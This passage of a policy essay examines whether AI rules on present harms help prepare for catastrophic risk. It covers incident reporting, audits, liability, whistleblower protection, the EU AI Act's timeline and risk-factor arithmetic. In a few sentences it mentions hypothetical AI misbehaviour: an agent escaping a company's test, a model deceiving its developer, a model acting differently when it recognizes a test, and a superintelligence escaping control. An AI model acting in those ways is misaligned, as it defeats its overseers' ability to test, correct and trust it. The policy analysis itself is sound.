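The stepping-stone argument is stronger for some tools of regulation than for others, because they differ in how well they transfer to catastrophic risks. Technical staff who test chatbots for present harms can use much the same methods to test whether chatbots will help with weapons, though they will also need a chemist and possibly a security clearance. A statistician who compares hiring rates would have less to contribute. Bullock puts more weight on administrative skill, which an agency can gain by regulating almost any subject. He doubts that any state agency could match the Commerce Department's decades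 of experience writing and enforcing complicated rules.

Incident reporting rules written for present harms can also help prepare for catastrophe if the law defines an incident broadly enough. A regulator needs forms, deadlines, secure channels and people to read the reports, whatever the reports are about. But rules for present harms tend to cover only events that have already caused harm. For high-risk systems, the European Union (EU) defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent broke out of a company's test and was stopped before it did any damage, that might not count, though anyone worried about losing control of AI would want to know about it. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen models, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody gets hurt.

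Audits are harder to transfer, but audits of bias and of catastrophic risk both need competent, independent auditors. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which Bullock expects will reward the auditors who cause the least trouble. A licensing system could reduce this problem for both kinds of audit.

A bias auditor can compare how often each group was selected across thousands of past decisions, but an auditor of catastrophic risk has no past catastrophes to count and has to test the model before any harm has occurred. To be 95 percent sure that a model fails disastrously in fewer than one in a million tasks, the auditor would need about 3 million independent tests without a failure. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3 million. Even that result would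 be reassuring only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way when it recognized a test.

Testing is also of little use unless someone can act on the results. Bullock complains that under the June draft a developer might hire an auditor, hand over the records and then ignore the advice. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would give an assessor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend its development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. State laws on deepfakes and chatbots offer little practice in using such a power. The EU's high-risk rules offer more relevant practice, because they require companies to assess a system before selling it.

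In principle, liability for present harms could extend to catastrophes. If a court holds that OpenAI should have protected ChatGPT's users from foreseeable harm, a later court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The threat of damages might also make a company more careful in general. But liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion could compensate for about 42,000 deaths at $11.8 million each. A disaster that killed a million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 42,000, and no one could sue after human extinction. Fines for breaking safety rules avoid this problem because the government can impose them before anyone is hurt. The March framework would weaken liability for both kinds of risk, since it would stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their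 models to break the law.

How well whistleblower protection for present harms also covers catastrophic risks depends on a few words in the statute. An employee who reports that hiring software discriminates is reporting a violation of law. An engineer who discovers that a model can design a pathogen may have no violation to report, because building such a model can be legal. The June draft protected only employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect both employees, because it also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security.

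Public trust is the least certain of these benefits. People who have seen an agency handle deepfakes competently may be more willing to let it inspect frontier models, but people may trust the agency less if its first rules seem burdensome or partisan. Trump's order cited Colorado's discrimination law as an example of states forcing "ideological bias" on AI, then set up a task force that could challenge any state AI law. A law on a present harm thus helped justify an attack that also threatened laws on catastrophic risk. Such a backlash is a more convincing explanation of how present-harm rules could cause delay than complacency among lawmakers, though the administration would probably have wanted preemption even without Colorado's law.

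### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the longest record of adding rules on advanced models to rules on present harms. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on how people use AI. It included bans on a few practices and duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending, education and policing, but no separate duties for general-purpose models.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but negotiators agreed on a version in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes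 systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

These rules cover more than catastrophe, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and fundamental rights. However, the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

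The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU changed some of those dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
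| Full enforcement of the model duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, give the new dates for the high-risk rules and the new bans. Shortly before the omnibus took effect, ComplexDiscovery (2026) confirmed that the EU's AI Office would still get its full enforcement role in August.

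The EU's experience is evidence against the reverse distraction claim, that rules for present harms delay preparation for catastrophe. The EU began with present harms, yet its duties for AI models started 28 months before its main high-risk rules will. Starting with a bill on present harms probably sped up the model duties. The Act took about 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, and the model duties began 12 months after that. A separate bill on models, proposed in January 2023 and moving at the same speed, would have started to apply in April 2027, 20 months later than the actual duties. The EU can act faster, since the omnibus took only about eight months, but the omnibus amended an existing law, which is the advantage the stepping-stone argument predicts.

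This advantage is narrower than proponents usually claim, though. The high-risk rules weren't yet in force when the model duties began, so companies and regulators had gained no experience from them. The staff didn't carry over either, since national authorities are responsible for most high-risk uses and the AI Office in Brussels is responsible for models. Having an open bill at the right moment helped the EU, but it wasn't essential, because American states have since passed frontier-risk laws without a broad AI law to attach them to.

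Combining the two kinds of rule was also risky. The dispute over models in late 2023 nearly defeated the whole Act, including its protections for job applicants and borrowers.

The omnibus delayed rules on present harms and left the model duties alone, which people who hold the original distraction claim could cite as support. But its stated purpose was to reduce the regulatory burden and fix implementation problems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. Those rules also affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers, while only a small number of developers train the largest models, so postponing the high-risk rules relieved far more businesses than postponing the model duties would have. The omnibus also added two bans on present harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it made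 it easier to use sensitive personal data to detect bias and gave the AI Office more enforcement work.

### Present harms that could lead to catastrophe

A few researchers think present harms could help cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and reinforce one another. Her example is a future in which manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken societies, until a shock they could once have survived makes them collapse permanently.

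If Kasirzadeh is right, some rules on present harms already prepare society for catastrophe, because preventing each harm leaves society a little stronger. This is true even if the rules don't build institutions for later use.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe several ways existing AI could act as an existential risk factor. Such a factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. Fear of falling behind in AI could drive countries into an arms race, discourage them from taking precautions and make them less willing to cooperate. Large technology companies can also become hard for governments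 to control. In 2021, when Australia wanted platforms to pay for news, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

A little arithmetic shows why risk factors could matter. If *w* is the chance of a great-power war, and *a* and *b* are the chances of extinction with and without one, then:

total risk = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

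Suppose that *w* is 20 percent, *a* is 3 percent and *b* is 1 percent, so the total risk is 1.4 percent. Lowering the chance of war by one percentage point reduces the total by 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000. In the earlier example, spending $100 million had to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 8.2 million to match saving 1,000 lives. A program could do that here by reducing the chance of war by about 1 in 164,000.

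The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure whether a law against deepfakes makes war less likely by even that much. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their causal pathways as a hypothesis and don't estimate how strong they are. Almost any social problem can be described as a risk factor, so the idea is a poor guide to priorities unless someone can show which links are strong. Insecure power grids and AI-driven arms races could lead to catastrophe fairly directly, while biased lending could do so only through a much longer chain of events. The better reason to stop biased lending is that it wrongs the borrowers.

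The argument that humanity gets no second attempt also applies less well to accumulative risk. People have many chances to notice and correct harms that build up over decades, so ordinary regulation could work well against them. The same rules might do almost nothing against a decisive catastrophe. A government unsure which kind of risk it faces has reason to prepare for both.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

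*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes a way around the theoretical dispute. It borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same decision without settling why. For example, two people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they think it has value in itself and the other because it could be the source of a medicine. Stix and Maas think that people focused on near-term and long-term AI risks could cooperate in the same way. One of their examples is protecting public debate from manipulation by AI, which some people would support to protect democracy now and others because a misinformed society would handle later dangers badly.

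People concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe could probably agree on whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but their different reasons would lead them to disagree about the details. A person who cares about injured users may be satisfied with a law that requires reports of injuries, while a person who fears loss of control will insist that it cover near misses. They will also disagree about what an agency with only 20 inspectors should do first.

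The fight over the Great American AI Act shows that these alliances can be useful but fragile. Child-safety advocates and people worried about catastrophe both opposed the draft's preemption because it threatened state laws that each group wanted. Bullock expects that many opponents would drop their objections, or even support the bill, if it clearly overrode only frontier-risk laws and replaced them with federal ones. Child-safety groups would then have little to lose, even if the federal rules were weak. People worried about catastrophe would have to judge whether those rules were good enough, and might have to fight weak ones with fewer allies.
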